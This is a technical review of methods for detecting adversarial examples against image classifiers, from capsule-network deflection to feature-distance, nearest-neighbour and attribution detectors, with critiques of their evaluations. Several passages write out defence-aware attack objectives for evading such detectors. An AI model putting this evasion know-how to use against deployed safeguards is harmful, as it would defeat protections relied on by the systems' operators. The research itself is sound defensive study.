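$$B(x')=\max\Big(0,\ \|x'-r_t(x')\|_2-\min_{j\neq t}\|x'-r_j(x')\|_2\Big)$$

In the second row of the invented example, this penalty would be 3.8 − 3.3 = 0.5. It would drop to zero once the copy from the capsule for 3 was the best, and the attack could then use its whole budget on the remaining goals.

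If an improved attack fooled the classifier only as often as CC-PGD does but escaped detection every time it succeeded, the undetected rate would rise from 28.9% to 46.8%.

### Random targets

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* describes its attacks as targeted but does not explain how the targets were chosen. In 2019, Qin and colleagues picked each target uniformly at random from the wrong labels, and the 2020 experiments probably used the same method.

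Attacking with a random target is harder than attacking with any wrong label allowed. CIFAR-10 offers nine wrong labels per image. If 28.9% of randomly chosen targets lead to an undetected success, an attacker who tried all nine would find an average of 2.6 that work on each image. The share of images at risk could range from 28.9%, if the same images are vulnerable for every target, to 100%, if the successes are spread evenly across images.

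The 2019 results suggest that the true figure is well above the lower end of this range. Against the earlier capsule detector on Fashion-MNIST, untargeted reconstructive attacks went undetected about two and a half times as often as targeted ones. The new checks might narrow that gap, since the local-best check is strict about similar classes. Still, the 28.9% for CC-PGD does not measure the risk from an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

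### A classifier that is unusually hard to fool

Plain PGD, which ignores the detector, reached its target only 49.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. At the common budget of 8/255, PGD's success rate against a standard convolutional network on this dataset is usually close to 100%. CC-PGD succeeded 46.8% of the time, so evading the detector lowered an already low success rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

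One possible explanation is that the network's features are harder to manipulate, as the researchers hoped. The other is that successful perturbations exist but PGD fails to find them because the gradients it follows don't reliably lead to them. Gu and colleagues conjectured the second for capsule networks with routing, and their Vote-Attack was much more effective than PGD applied to the network's final output. If the same is true of the Deflection network, its undetected rate is too low for a reason unrelated to the three checks. If a better attack reached the target 95% of the time and the same 62% of its successes escaped detection, the undetected rate would be 59%.

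*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* tests the strength of its attacks with sanity checks for known symptoms of misleading gradients. Many-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, attacks that use the model's own gradients should beat attacks built on a substitute, and success should approach 100% as the allowed perturbation grows. The 2019 capsule network met the first two expectations. On MNIST, the one-step FGSM attack reached its target on 3% of images, compared with 82% for the many-step BIM. On CIFAR-10, far fewer reconstructive attacks went undetected when Qin and colleagues built them on a substitute network instead of the real one.

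Passing these checks rules out crude failures, such as gradients that are zero almost everywhere, but it cannot show that an attack is close to the best possible. The gradient attacks may all share the same poor route through the network, and then more steps will improve them without bringing them near the worst case. PGD looked strong in this way against the capsule network that Gu and colleagues studied, but the Vote-Attack did better.

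### No outside test of the complete detector

Searches by title found no independent test of this exact model, with its background capsules, cycle-consistency loss and three checks, though a paper on another subject could include one. The closest test is by Gu and colleagues, who combined the Vote-Attack with the reconstructive attack. They date the detector they attacked to 2020, but it is the earlier design, which has neither a local-best nor a cycle-consistency check, so their success against it does not count as a result against the Deflection detector.

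The designers estimated the 28.9% themselves, using an attack that left out one of the checks and probably aimed at random classes. Each of those choices can only make the defence look stronger than it is against the best attacker, so 28.9% is best treated as a lower limit on the undetected rate for that attacker at the same budget and false positive rate. Tramèr's result linking detection to robust classification gives a way to judge the figure without a new attack. The designers defend the figure by arguing that many undetected images had come to look like the target class, which they tested by asking people to label the images.

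## Whether undetected attacks come to look like the target class

The undetected rate counts every image that fools the classifier and passes the detector as a mistake. This is fair only if the image still shows what it showed before the attack, and the Deflection paper argues that it often doesn't. If an attacker can get a 3 accepted as an 8 only by making it look like an 8, the network's label is right and the attack has failed. The paper measures how often this happens by having people label attacked images.

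### What the claim requires

Let R be the undetected rate and q the share of undetected attacks in which people also see the target class. The share of attempts that cause a real mistake is then

$$H = R\,(1-q)$$

On CIFAR-10, R was 28.9% for CC-PGD, the designers' own attack on their detector. The rate of real mistakes would fall to 10% only if people saw the target class in about 65% of the undetected images.

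A high q in one experiment would not prove that the detector forces attackers to make images that look like the target class. PGD and CC-PGD make whatever pixel changes help the attack within the allowed limit, and neither is designed to keep the image looking like its original class. An attacker who wants people to still see a 3 could add that requirement, for example by making sure that a separate classifier, trained to resist perturbations, still labels the image a 3. If the strong form of the deflection claim is true, this attack would usually fail, because nearly every image within the limit that is classified as an 8 without being detected also looks like an 8. The designers did not run such an attack.

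Deflection also protects against only some attackers. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter needs people to still see the banned content, so a deflected attack is useless to them. But an attacker who alters a scan of a meter so that a classifier reads a 3 as an 8 gains just as much if people also see an 8 in the scan, because the meter itself still shows a 3.

Researchers also define adversarial examples differently. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) assumes that small perturbations leave an image's true class unchanged, and does not require them to be imperceptible. That requirement would rule out adversarial examples for people, since changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives. One of the paper's images is a cat perturbed to look like a dog, with the cat's whiskers and the outline of its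 head still visible. Under the paper's definition, this is a cat that people mistake for a dog, but under the Deflection designers' definition the image is no longer adversarial, because a network that answers "dog" agrees with people.

### Asking people to read house numbers

Qin (2020), in *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, her doctoral dissertation, describes the labelling study. It recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a web service that pays for small tasks, and showed them SVHN house numbers one at a time. They had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, and if the picture contained several digits, the one nearest the centre. They had no time limit and did not know the purpose of the study. Each image came at random from one of five sets:

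- clean test images;
- black-box PGD and CC-PGD attacks that fooled the Deflection network and escaped its detector;
- white-box PGD and CC-PGD attacks that did the same;
- black-box PGD attacks that fooled an ordinary convolutional network;
- white-box PGD attacks that fooled the convolutional network.

No attack changed a pixel value by more than 16/255. The convolutional network had the same architecture as the Deflection network's classifier, except that a convolutional layer replaced the capsule layer.

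In the study, five people labeled each of 1,500 images. They saw the target class in 69.7% of the black-box attacks on the Deflection network, compared with 14.3% of those on the convolutional network. If the five sets of images were about the same size, each had around 300, and chance would shift the first figure by only about five percentage points and the second by about four, which is too little to explain the 55-point gap. White-box attacks on the Deflection network resembled the target class less often than black-box ones.

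The result is more convincing because the people labelling house numbers could look for as long as they liked. Most of the images in the 2018 work on fooling people had an effect only when people saw them briefly.

### What happened to images people disagreed about

Qin calculated the percentages from "uniformly labeled images", which most naturally means images that received the same label from all five people. The calculation would then exclude all other images. For example, if 150 of 300 images got a unanimous label and 105 of those labels matched the target class, the reported share would be 70%, even though all five people chose the target class for only 35% of the 300 images.

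Requiring unanimity keeps out careless answers, since five people picking digits at random would all agree on only about one image in 10,000. But it also removes the ambiguous images that matter most here. If an attacked image looks equally like a 3 and an 8, and each person picks one of the two at random, all five will agree only about 6% of the time. Such an image would almost always be dropped from the results, even though the network's label for it isn't clearly right. The number of unanimous images in each set would show how much this matters.

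*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed data from an earlier study that had claimed people can decipher adversarial images, and added new experiments. It found that people and networks agree only weakly about such images, and that how much they agree depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the task. In the house-number study, people had to name a digit even if they saw none. Offering "can't tell" as an answer would separate images that look like an 8 from those that merely look more like an 8 than like any other digit.

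### Which attacks people saw

People saw only attacks that had fooled the Deflection network and escaped its detector. On SVHN, black-box PGD fooled the network in 28.7% of attempts and black-box CC-PGD in 37.0%, and the detector then caught some of these. The remaining attacks may have been unusually easy cases, such as a faint 3 that needs only a couple of strokes to become an 8. The 69.7% does not measure how hard it would be to turn an average house number into a randomly chosen digit.

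Still, the black-box result is good for the defence. At most 37.0% of CC-PGD attempts got through, so if the 69.7% figure holds for those, no more than about 11% of all attempts caused a real mistake. But the study's headline figure comes from this black-box setting, where the attacker is weaker. White-box CC-PGD attacks fooled the network in 69.0% of attempts, their undetected rate was much higher, and a smaller share of their images looked like the target class.

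Qin takes the difference to suggest that an attacker without access to the parameters can escape detection only if the image is deflected. A likely reason is that a perturbation built on a substitute network transfers only if it changes features that both networks use, such as the visible shape of a digit. An attacker who can read the parameters can also exploit quirks of that one network, which may mean nothing to a person.

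The comparison with the convolutional network also changes several things at once. Attacks on the convolutional network only had to fool a classifier, while attacks on the Deflection network also had to pass three checks. Some of the attacks on the Deflection network came from CC-PGD, which pulls the image towards the network's own reconstruction of the target class. The higher share could therefore come from the capsules, the checks or the attack. Showing people the attacks that fooled the Deflection network but were caught by its detector would help to separate these explanations. If those images also looked like the target class, the classifier would explain the higher share. If they still looked like the original digit, the checks would be letting through the images that had changed most.

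The checks themselves may explain why undetected attacks resemble the target class. CC-PGD was not directly designed to pass the local-best check, which flags an image if the reconstruction for another class fits it better. On SVHN, this check was more effective against CC-PGD than the cycle-consistency check was. The undetected images therefore passed it by luck, and they were probably the ones that most resembled the target class.

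People also saw no examples of the Carlini-Wagner or elastic-net attacks, which fooled the Deflection network on SVHN in 97.6% and 100% of white-box attempts. The detector catches most of these attacks, but both are designed to make very small changes, so the few it misses are the least likely to look like a different digit.

### Why digits are easier to redraw than objects

For CIFAR-10, Qin did not measure how often people saw the target class. The dissertation shows one hand-picked attack for each of the ten classes, with changes of up to 25/255, more than three times the 8/255 limit used for the 28.9% undetected rate. The pictures in these examples have visibly acquired features of the target class. But Qin acknowledges that attacks on CIFAR-10 "do not reliably resemble the target class", although they are much harder to identify than clean images.

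An image that nobody can identify is also a poor outcome for the defence. The original label may no longer fit the image, but the network's label doesn't fit either, and the detector should have rejected it. The CIFAR-10 evidence therefore doesn't justify lowering the 28.9% figure.

A few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, whereas turning a ship into a dog means replacing most of the picture. The budget matters as well, and a simple calculation for a dark digit on a lighter wall shows how much. To hide a stroke, an attacker with budget ε can lighten the stroke by ε and darken the wall around it by ε, which cuts the contrast between them by 2ε. Doing the reverse on blank wall draws a new stroke with a contrast of 2ε. In steps on the 0 to 255 scale:

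| Contrast of the original digit | Budget | Contrast left in a hidden stroke | Contrast of a new stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| 150 | 16 | 118 | 32 |
| 150 | 25 | 100 | 50 |

The new stroke stands out more than the hidden one only if the digit's original contrast is below 4ε. That limit is 64, a quarter of the full range, for a budget of 16, and 32 for a budget of 8. The calculation ignores colour and blur, but it suggests that a deflection rate measured at 16/255 would fall at 8/255 even on the same house numbers, and that most deflected images started out faint. Qin's collection of attacked images could be used to check whether they did.

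### Networks trained to resist perturbations

Capsules may not be necessary for deflection. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues reported that the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlight features that people recognise, such as the outline of an object, while the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise. Researchers now call the recognisable kind perceptually aligned gradients. Attacks on an adversarially trained network also produce images with visible features of the target class if the allowed perturbation is large enough.

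The usual explanation is that ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training penalises this reliance, so the network depends more on large, visible features. An attacker who follows the gradient then changes those features.

The ordinary convolutional network in the labelling study is a weak baseline because attacks on such networks rarely come to resemble the target class, as Qin and colleagues had already noted in 2019. A network trained against perturbations of 16/255 would be a stronger baseline. If people saw the target class in about 70% of the attacks on that network, deflection would not be unique to the Deflection network's capsules and checks. The Deflection network would still be notable for achieving this without training on attacks.

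Perceptually aligned gradients don't guarantee robustness in either kind of network. An attack that follows the obvious gradient can miss damaging perturbations, as happened in Gu and colleagues' experiments on capsule networks. The perturbations it misses need not resemble anything.

### Budgets that change the true label

A large enough per-pixel budget lets an attacker change what the image shows. On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could turn every digit into the same flat grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

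Some images change class under much smaller perturbations. In 2020, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues changed the class people saw in an image while keeping the perturbation within limits under which the network's label provably could not change. In these cases, called invariance-based adversarial examples, the network wrongly keeps the old label. The usual measure of robust accuracy counts that label as correct, because it compares every answer with the label of the unperturbed image. If another digit had been altered to look like an 8, the measure would count "8" as a wrong answer.

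In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label CIFAR-10 images that had been attacked at the usual budget of 8/255 and had fooled their best adversarially trained network. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer matched their original labels. Even if the Deflection network's undetected attacks included every such image, and people saw the target class in all of them, about 19 of the 28.9 percentage points would remain as real mistakes. This figure is rough and could be higher or lower, because Bartoldson and colleagues' images came from attacks on a different kind of network.

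## Comparing an input's features with those of its predicted class

Qin and colleagues had to train a new network for their three checks, but a defender who already has a classifier can use its internal activations instead. The defender runs clean training images through the network, records the activations of one or more layers, and summarises what is normal. The detector then measures how far a new image's activations lie from that summary. A photograph of a cat that the network confidently labels "dog" may still have activations before the last layer that are unusual for a dog.

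Comparing features doesn't require reconstructing the input, so blurry reconstructions and busy backgrounds are no longer a problem in themselves. The difficulty is defining when a list of several hundred feature values is unusual. Three detectors from 2018 did this in different ways. One used the distance to a class average, another used the spacing of nearby training images, and the third used the labels of those images.

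### Mahalanobis distance to the class averages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise a layer with one average per class and one covariance matrix for all classes together. If h(x) is the list of activations for image x, they compute

$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

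where N_c is the number of training images in class c and N is the total. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features tend to rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

$$D_c(x)=\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

A deviation adds much more to this distance if it is in a direction in which clean images rarely vary. The detector flags an image if its distance to the closest class is too large.

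Classes share one covariance matrix because each class alone has too few examples for a stable estimate, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. CIFAR-100, for instance, has 500 training images per class. If the layer has 512 features, the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse, because 500 images vary around their average in at most 499 independent directions.

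### Two features and two classes

Suppose that a layer has only two features, with an average of (6, 3) for cats and (10, 3) for dogs. Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise together. If an image differs from a class average by a in the first feature and b in the second, then

$$D_c=\frac{a^2+b^2-1.6\,ab}{0.36}$$

The threshold is a squared distance of 6 because, when features are normally distributed, about 95% of clean images fall within that distance of their own class average. The last column gives the probability of "cat" that a softmax classifier would compute from the same two distributions.

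| Features | Squared distance to cat | Squared distance to dog | Flagged | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 1.1 | 41.1 | No | over 99.9% |
| (7, 2) | 10.0 | 14.4 | Yes | 90% |
| (1, 3) | 69.4 | 225.0 | Yes | over 99.9% |

The points (7, 4) and (7, 2) are the same straight-line distance from the cat average, (6, 3). But cats often have both features one unit above average, as at (7, 4), and rarely have one feature a unit above and the other a unit below, as at (7, 2). The point (1, 3) is far from both classes, but softmax still gives "cat" a probability close to 1 because it depends only on the difference between the point's distances to the two classes.

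Lee and colleagues justify the method by showing that if the features of each class are normally distributed with a shared covariance, the class probabilities follow the softmax formula. They infer that the features of a trained softmax network might be normally distributed. This does not follow, because a softmax network can also be accurate when its features are distributed in many other ways. They also found that labelling each image by its nearest class average was about as accurate as using softmax. This supports the positions of the averages but not the assumed spread of clean images around them, which the threshold depends on.

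The score also does not use the predicted label. If an attacked image of a cat is labeled "dog" but still has the features (7, 4) in a middle layer, its distance is 1.1 to the closest class and 41.1 to the predicted class. The score uses the first distance, so that layer does not flag the image. A detector meant to test the label itself should use the distance to the predicted class, with a threshold set for each layer on clean images.

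### How quickly neighbours accumulate

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes the data around an image instead of its distance from a class. In a plane, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, so a point among evenly scattered data gains four times as many neighbours. In three dimensions it gains eight times as many. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define it as

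$$\mathrm{LID}=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

where F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r. They estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.0, 3.5, 3.8 and 4.0, it is 8.5. We would expect the second pattern, with no close neighbours and then many at about the same distance, for a point slightly off the manifold of clean data. Ma and colleagues argue that an adversarial example should have a higher LID because a perturbation can use every pixel direction and the example's neighbours tend to come from more than one manifold. In one of their illustrations, a normal point has an LID of 1.53 and an adversarial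 point has an LID of 4.36, although both have the same number of neighbours at the same average distance.

To score an image, the detector draws 100 random clean training images and computes the new image's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) among them at every layer. On CIFAR-10, this gives 26 values, each computed from the 20 nearest neighbours. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images combines these values into one score. The noisy images have random changes as large as the adversarial ones and count as harmless, so that the detector doesn't just learn to flag noise. The neighbours can belong to any class, so LID doesn't directly check the predicted label.

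Ma and colleagues reported that their LID detector had an AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack of 0.99 on MNIST, 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. Its AUROC against a one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10 was only 0.82. When Lee and colleagues ran the detector on CIFAR-10 with their own networks, its AUROC against Carlini-Wagner was 0.80 to 0.82. The earlier result did not carry over to their setup, but it was not necessarily wrong, because the two papers used different networks and attack settings.

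### Training on one attack and meeting another

Both detectors need adversarial examples for training. Lee and colleagues compute a distance at several layers and, like Ma and colleagues, fit a logistic regression to weight the layers. They used 10% of the test images for this and evaluated on the rest. The table gives AUROC for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, first with detectors trained on the same attack used in the test, then with detectors trained only on FGSM.

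| Attack in the test | Mahalanobis, same attack | Mahalanobis, FGSM only | LID, same attack | LID, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.954 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.822 | 0.775 |

The loss is small for BIM, a close relative of FGSM, and large for DeepFool. It also depends on the network. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector did equally well against DeepFool either way, but with a ResNet on SVHN it fell from 0.957 to 0.722. (The introduction to the paper presents 95.8% as the share of Carlini-Wagner attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate. Its results list the same number as AUROC, so the introduction probably mislabels it.)

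A detector's ranking can even reverse when the attack changes. Ma and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the one-step attack, with the prediction's instability under dropout as its only feature. Its AUROC was 0.03 against a version of BIM that runs for 50 steps. The extra steps push an image so far past the class boundary that its label becomes more stable than a clean image's, so the detector ranks almost every adversarial image as less suspicious than clean images.

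Attackers can produce a similar mismatch with an existing attack. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The LID detector's performance depended heavily on this setting, and training the detector on a mixture of settings did not fix this. The detector was also ineffective against examples built on a different network, even though none of these attacks took it into account.

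### How an attacker lowers a distance in feature space

The two-feature example shows what an attacker who does know the detector can do. At (7, 2), the squared distance to the cat average is 10. Its gradient is +10 for the first feature and −10 for the second, so lowering the first and raising the second reduces it fastest. If each moves by 0.3, to (6.7, 2.3), the squared distance falls to 4.9 and the image passes. Activations are differentiable functions of the pixels, so the chain rule converts this into pixel changes. To get the label t past the detector, an attacker can minimise

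$$J(x')=\ell_t(x')+\lambda\max\big(0,\,D_t(x')-\theta\big)$$

where ℓ_t falls as the network favours class t, θ is the threshold and λ balances the two goals.

Lee and colleagues use the same gradient for defence. Before scoring an image, they change its pixels by one small step that reduces its distance to the closest class, because this separates normal images from abnormal ones more clearly. In a test with a CIFAR-10 network that accepted 95% of normal images, the step raised the share of house-number images rejected from 54.5% to 92.3%. One small step can therefore change the distances substantially, and an attacker can take hundreds of steps.

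Whatever distance is used, a score computed from the recorded activations cannot distinguish a perturbed photograph of a cat from a real photograph of a dog if both produce the same activations. An attacker therefore needs only a perturbation within the budget that brings the activations close enough. Sabour and colleagues showed in 2015 that small perturbations could make an image's internal activations closely resemble those of an unrelated image. Recording more layers makes the activations harder to match, but Lee and colleagues average each feature map into a single number to save computation, which leaves the attacker fewer numbers to match.

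Ma and colleagues tested a defence-aware attack that added local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measured at the layer before softmax, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images when the detector used only that layer, and on all of them when the detector used every layer. But LID depends on an image's nearest neighbours, which change abruptly as the image is altered, so its gradient is a poor guide for the attack, and the high failure rate may reflect a poor search. In the all-layer test, the attack also optimised LID at only one of the layers the detector used.

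In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided the gradient problem by ignoring LID and building high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier. The detector missed nearly all of them, and accuracy fell to about 5% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Their paper covered several defences from the same conference, and Wiyatno and colleagues describe those it defeated as relying on gradient masking, which Gu and colleagues suspected in capsule networks. However, Ma and colleagues had presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples. They used default attack settings and left robustness to attack confidence for future work.

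The outside evidence on Mahalanobis scores is less direct. All the adversarial examples in Lee and colleagues' tables came from fixed attacks. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* targeted Mahalanobis scores and found them vulnerable, but in the related task of detecting images from outside the training classes. That result weakens confidence in the 2018 detector but doesn't provide a corrected AUROC for adversarial examples.

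### Votes from the nearest training images

Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, does compare the input with particular labels. At each layer ℓ, it finds the k training images with the most similar activations, a set Ω_ℓ(x), and counts how many have a label other than j:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\ell}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\ell(x):\,y_i\neq j\}\big|$$

It then compares this count with the counts for a calibration set C of clean images and their true labels:

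$$p_j(x)=\frac{\big|\{(x',y')\in C:\ \alpha(x',y')\ge\alpha(x,j)\}\big|}{|C|}$$

The class with the largest p_j becomes the label, and that largest value is the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose the method finds ten neighbours in each of three layers for an attacked image of a cat. In the first layer, nine are cats and one is a dog. In the second, six are cats, three are dogs and one is from another class. In the third, one is a cat and nine are dogs. Of the 30 neighbours, 17 are not dogs and 14 are not cats. If only 8 of 1,000 calibration images have 17 or more neighbours from outside their own class, and 20 have 14 or more, then p is 0.008 for "dog" and 0.020 for "cat". If no other class has a higher p, the credibility is 0.020, and a detector that rejects everything below 0.05 flags the image.

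The credibility of a clean image is at least the p-value of its true label, so it falls below the 0.05 threshold for at most about 5% of clean images that resemble the calibration set. The method also needs no adversarial examples, so new attacks do not make its training out of date. However, the defender must store the activations of the training images and search them for every input.

Papernot and McDaniel reported that the votes recovered the correct label for many attacked images. The vote count changes in jumps, which made it hard to attack with gradients. Sitawarin and Wagner solved this in 2019 by replacing the count with a smooth approximation and moving the image's activations towards those of training images from a wrong class. Their attack was much more effective against the method than earlier attacks.

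### Contrastive auxiliary networks

A natural improvement is to reshape the features so that the classes lie further apart. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, leave the classifier unchanged and attach a small auxiliary network to each of several layers. Each one compresses the layer's activations into a vector of length one. Training pulls this vector towards a learned centre for its class and away from the other centres. With y for the correct class and θ_j for the angle between the vector and the centre of class j, the loss in its usual form is

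$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The scale s sharpens the comparison, and the margin m makes training stricter. With m = 0.5 radians (29 degrees), an image whose features are 40 degrees from its own class centre is treated as if they were 69 degrees away, so training must bring them closer to the centre than a correct label alone would require.

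Training uses only clean images. An existing detector, either deep k-nearest neighbours or deep neural rejection, then works on the new vectors. Deep neural rejection places a separate classifier at each of several layers and rejects an input when their combined output fits no class. Mizrahi and colleagues tested the resulting detectors on three datasets and three kinds of network, first with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, and then with defence-aware attacks. They used Sitawarin and Wagner's defence-aware attack against the feature-based detectors.

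They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) with the true positive rate R as 2PR/(P + R). In the last row of the table, half of the inputs are assumed to be adversarial.

| Detector | Average F1, fixed attacks | Average F1, defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Deep neural rejection | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Deep neural rejection with auxiliary networks | 90.1 | 70.0 |
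| Autoencoder, using reconstruction error and change in prediction | 88.9 | 66.6 to 66.9 |
| Flagging every input | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Against fixed attacks, the auxiliary networks add almost 12 points to deep neural rejection. Under the defence-aware attack, the combination is only 3.3 points better than flagging every input, and in four of the nine pairings of dataset and network it is no better. The best result, 80.6, came from a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and Wagner designed the defence-aware attack for deep k-nearest neighbours, so an attack designed for the auxiliary networks might be more effective.

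The fixed-attack figures are also optimistic, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each combination of detector, attack, budget, network and dataset. A defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do this. Some rival detectors have F1 scores near zero, although the best threshold always gives at least 66.7 when half of the inputs are adversarial. The threshold search for those detectors was probably restricted, so the comparisons with them are unreliable.

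### MeetSafe and the choice of features

Stenhuis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MeetSafe*, take the opposite approach and discard most features, keeping only the most informative. They found that clean and adversarial images differ strongly in some hidden features and hardly at all in others. The detector estimates how densely clean data surround an input by averaging over random subsets of the selected features, then fits a mixture of normal distributions and flags inputs in regions of low density. Because the features are selected by how they respond to attacks, the method seems to need adversarial examples for its design, with the same risk as before when the attack changes.

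Stenhuis and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 96% for classic attacks, 79% for white-box attacks and 74% for adaptive attacks, which are made with knowledge of the defence. They list the white-box attacks separately from the adaptive ones, so the white-box attacks presumably used the classifier's gradients without trying to evade the detector. If half of the test inputs were clean and the detector flagged 5% of those, an accuracy of 74% would mean it caught 53% of the attacks.

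### Attribution to a trusted set

Every detector so far looks for unusual activations, and an attacker can imitate normal ones. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, try to avoid this weakness by changing the network's parameters instead of examining its activations. They take up to 2,000 small random steps around the trained parameters w. At each step they record the loss on the new input, treating the network's own prediction f(x) as the correct label, and the loss on a set of trusted clean images. If the network handles a new photograph of a dog in the same way as trusted photographs of dogs, the losses should rise and fall together. One version of the score is

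$$s(x)=\max_c\ \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{z\in T_c}\mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z;w),\ \ell(x,f(x);w)\big)$$

where T_c contains the trusted images of class c. A low score means that no class in the trusted set accounts for the network's behaviour.

Keenan and colleagues designed the method mainly to find backdoors, which are hidden responses that someone trains into a network and activates with a trigger. In a smaller test on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square (an attack that makes random square-shaped changes without using gradients) and 0.880 for FGSM. The test used only fixed attacks, and Keenan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

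These figures come from an offline version that processes all the test inputs together and also uses the correlations between them. Keenan and colleagues think such gains arise partly because anomalous inputs resemble one another and form clusters. A service that receives one attack among thousands of clean images would have no cluster of attacks to detect, so its results could be worse.

The theoretical argument for the method is also stronger for backdoors than for adversarial examples. A backdoor must not harm accuracy on clean images, so it should depend on parameter directions that hardly affect the network's predictions for them. The loss on backdoored images should therefore correlate weakly with the loss on clean images. An adversarial example attacks a network that nobody has tampered with, and it may exploit patterns that the network also uses for clean images, in which case the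 correlation could stay high.

Avoiding activations does not make the score impossible to attack either. The loss at each set of parameters is still a differentiable function of the input, so an attacker could add the correlation to the objective and optimise it. This would take a lot of computation, because every step would involve many versions of the network. Scoring is also computationally heavy for the defender, taking about 0.12 seconds per image on an H100 graphics processor with 2,000 parameter samples. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a faster activation-based detector to select suspicious inputs and their own detector to confirm them. The second detector would then never check an input that evades the first.

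## Comparing layers, altered copies and second models

A detector can also check a single input for disagreement between two layers of one network, between the network's outputs for an image and an altered copy, or between the outputs of two different models. The defender still needs clean data to measure how much disagreement is normal, but doesn't have to search stored training images for neighbours, which deep k-nearest neighbours requires. To avoid detection, the attacker has to fool both sides of the comparison in matching ways, which is harder when the two sides have little in common.

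### Predictions and paths across layers

Shiqing Ma, Yingqi Liu and colleagues, who are not the group behind the LID detector, proposed network invariant checking in 2019. For each layer, a one-class model learns a boundary around the activations of clean images. The method also trains a small softmax classifier on each layer to predict the class from that layer alone. Further one-class models learn which pairs of predictions from consecutive layers are normal. If the probability of "dog" usually rises gradually from layer to layer, a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 is suspicious even when both layers' activations look ordinary. In the researchers' own tests on 11 kinds of attack, the method detected over 90% of attacks with few false positives.

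Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, compare an image's whole path through the network with the average path of each class. At each layer l, they average the features of all training images in class c to get μ. They then measure the cosine similarity between this average and the new image's features h, and add up the similarities with weights ω:

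$$S_c(x)=\sum_l \omega_l\,\frac{h^l(x)\cdot\mu_c^l}{\|h^l(x)\|\,\|\mu_c^l\|}$$

The detector flags the image if its largest S_c is below a threshold. Suppose an attacked image of a cat has similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 to the cat averages at three successive layers, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 to the dog averages. With equal weights, it scores 0.53 for cat and 0.57 for dog. A clean image of a dog with similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to the dog averages scores 0.77 for dog. The threshold that Sun and colleagues used, 0.6855, separates the two images. The attacked image scores lower because it is closer to the cat averages at the first two layers and to the dog average at the third.

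On CIFAR-10, this threshold caught 80.3% of attacks on a ResNet-20. The attacks used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a budget of 8/255. Sun and colleagues give no false positive rate, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum. They relabel only flagged images, using a vote of three middle layers. This lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 82.8%, so the detector must have flagged at least 9.3% of clean images. For a ResNet-18, the same calculation gives at least 12.2%.

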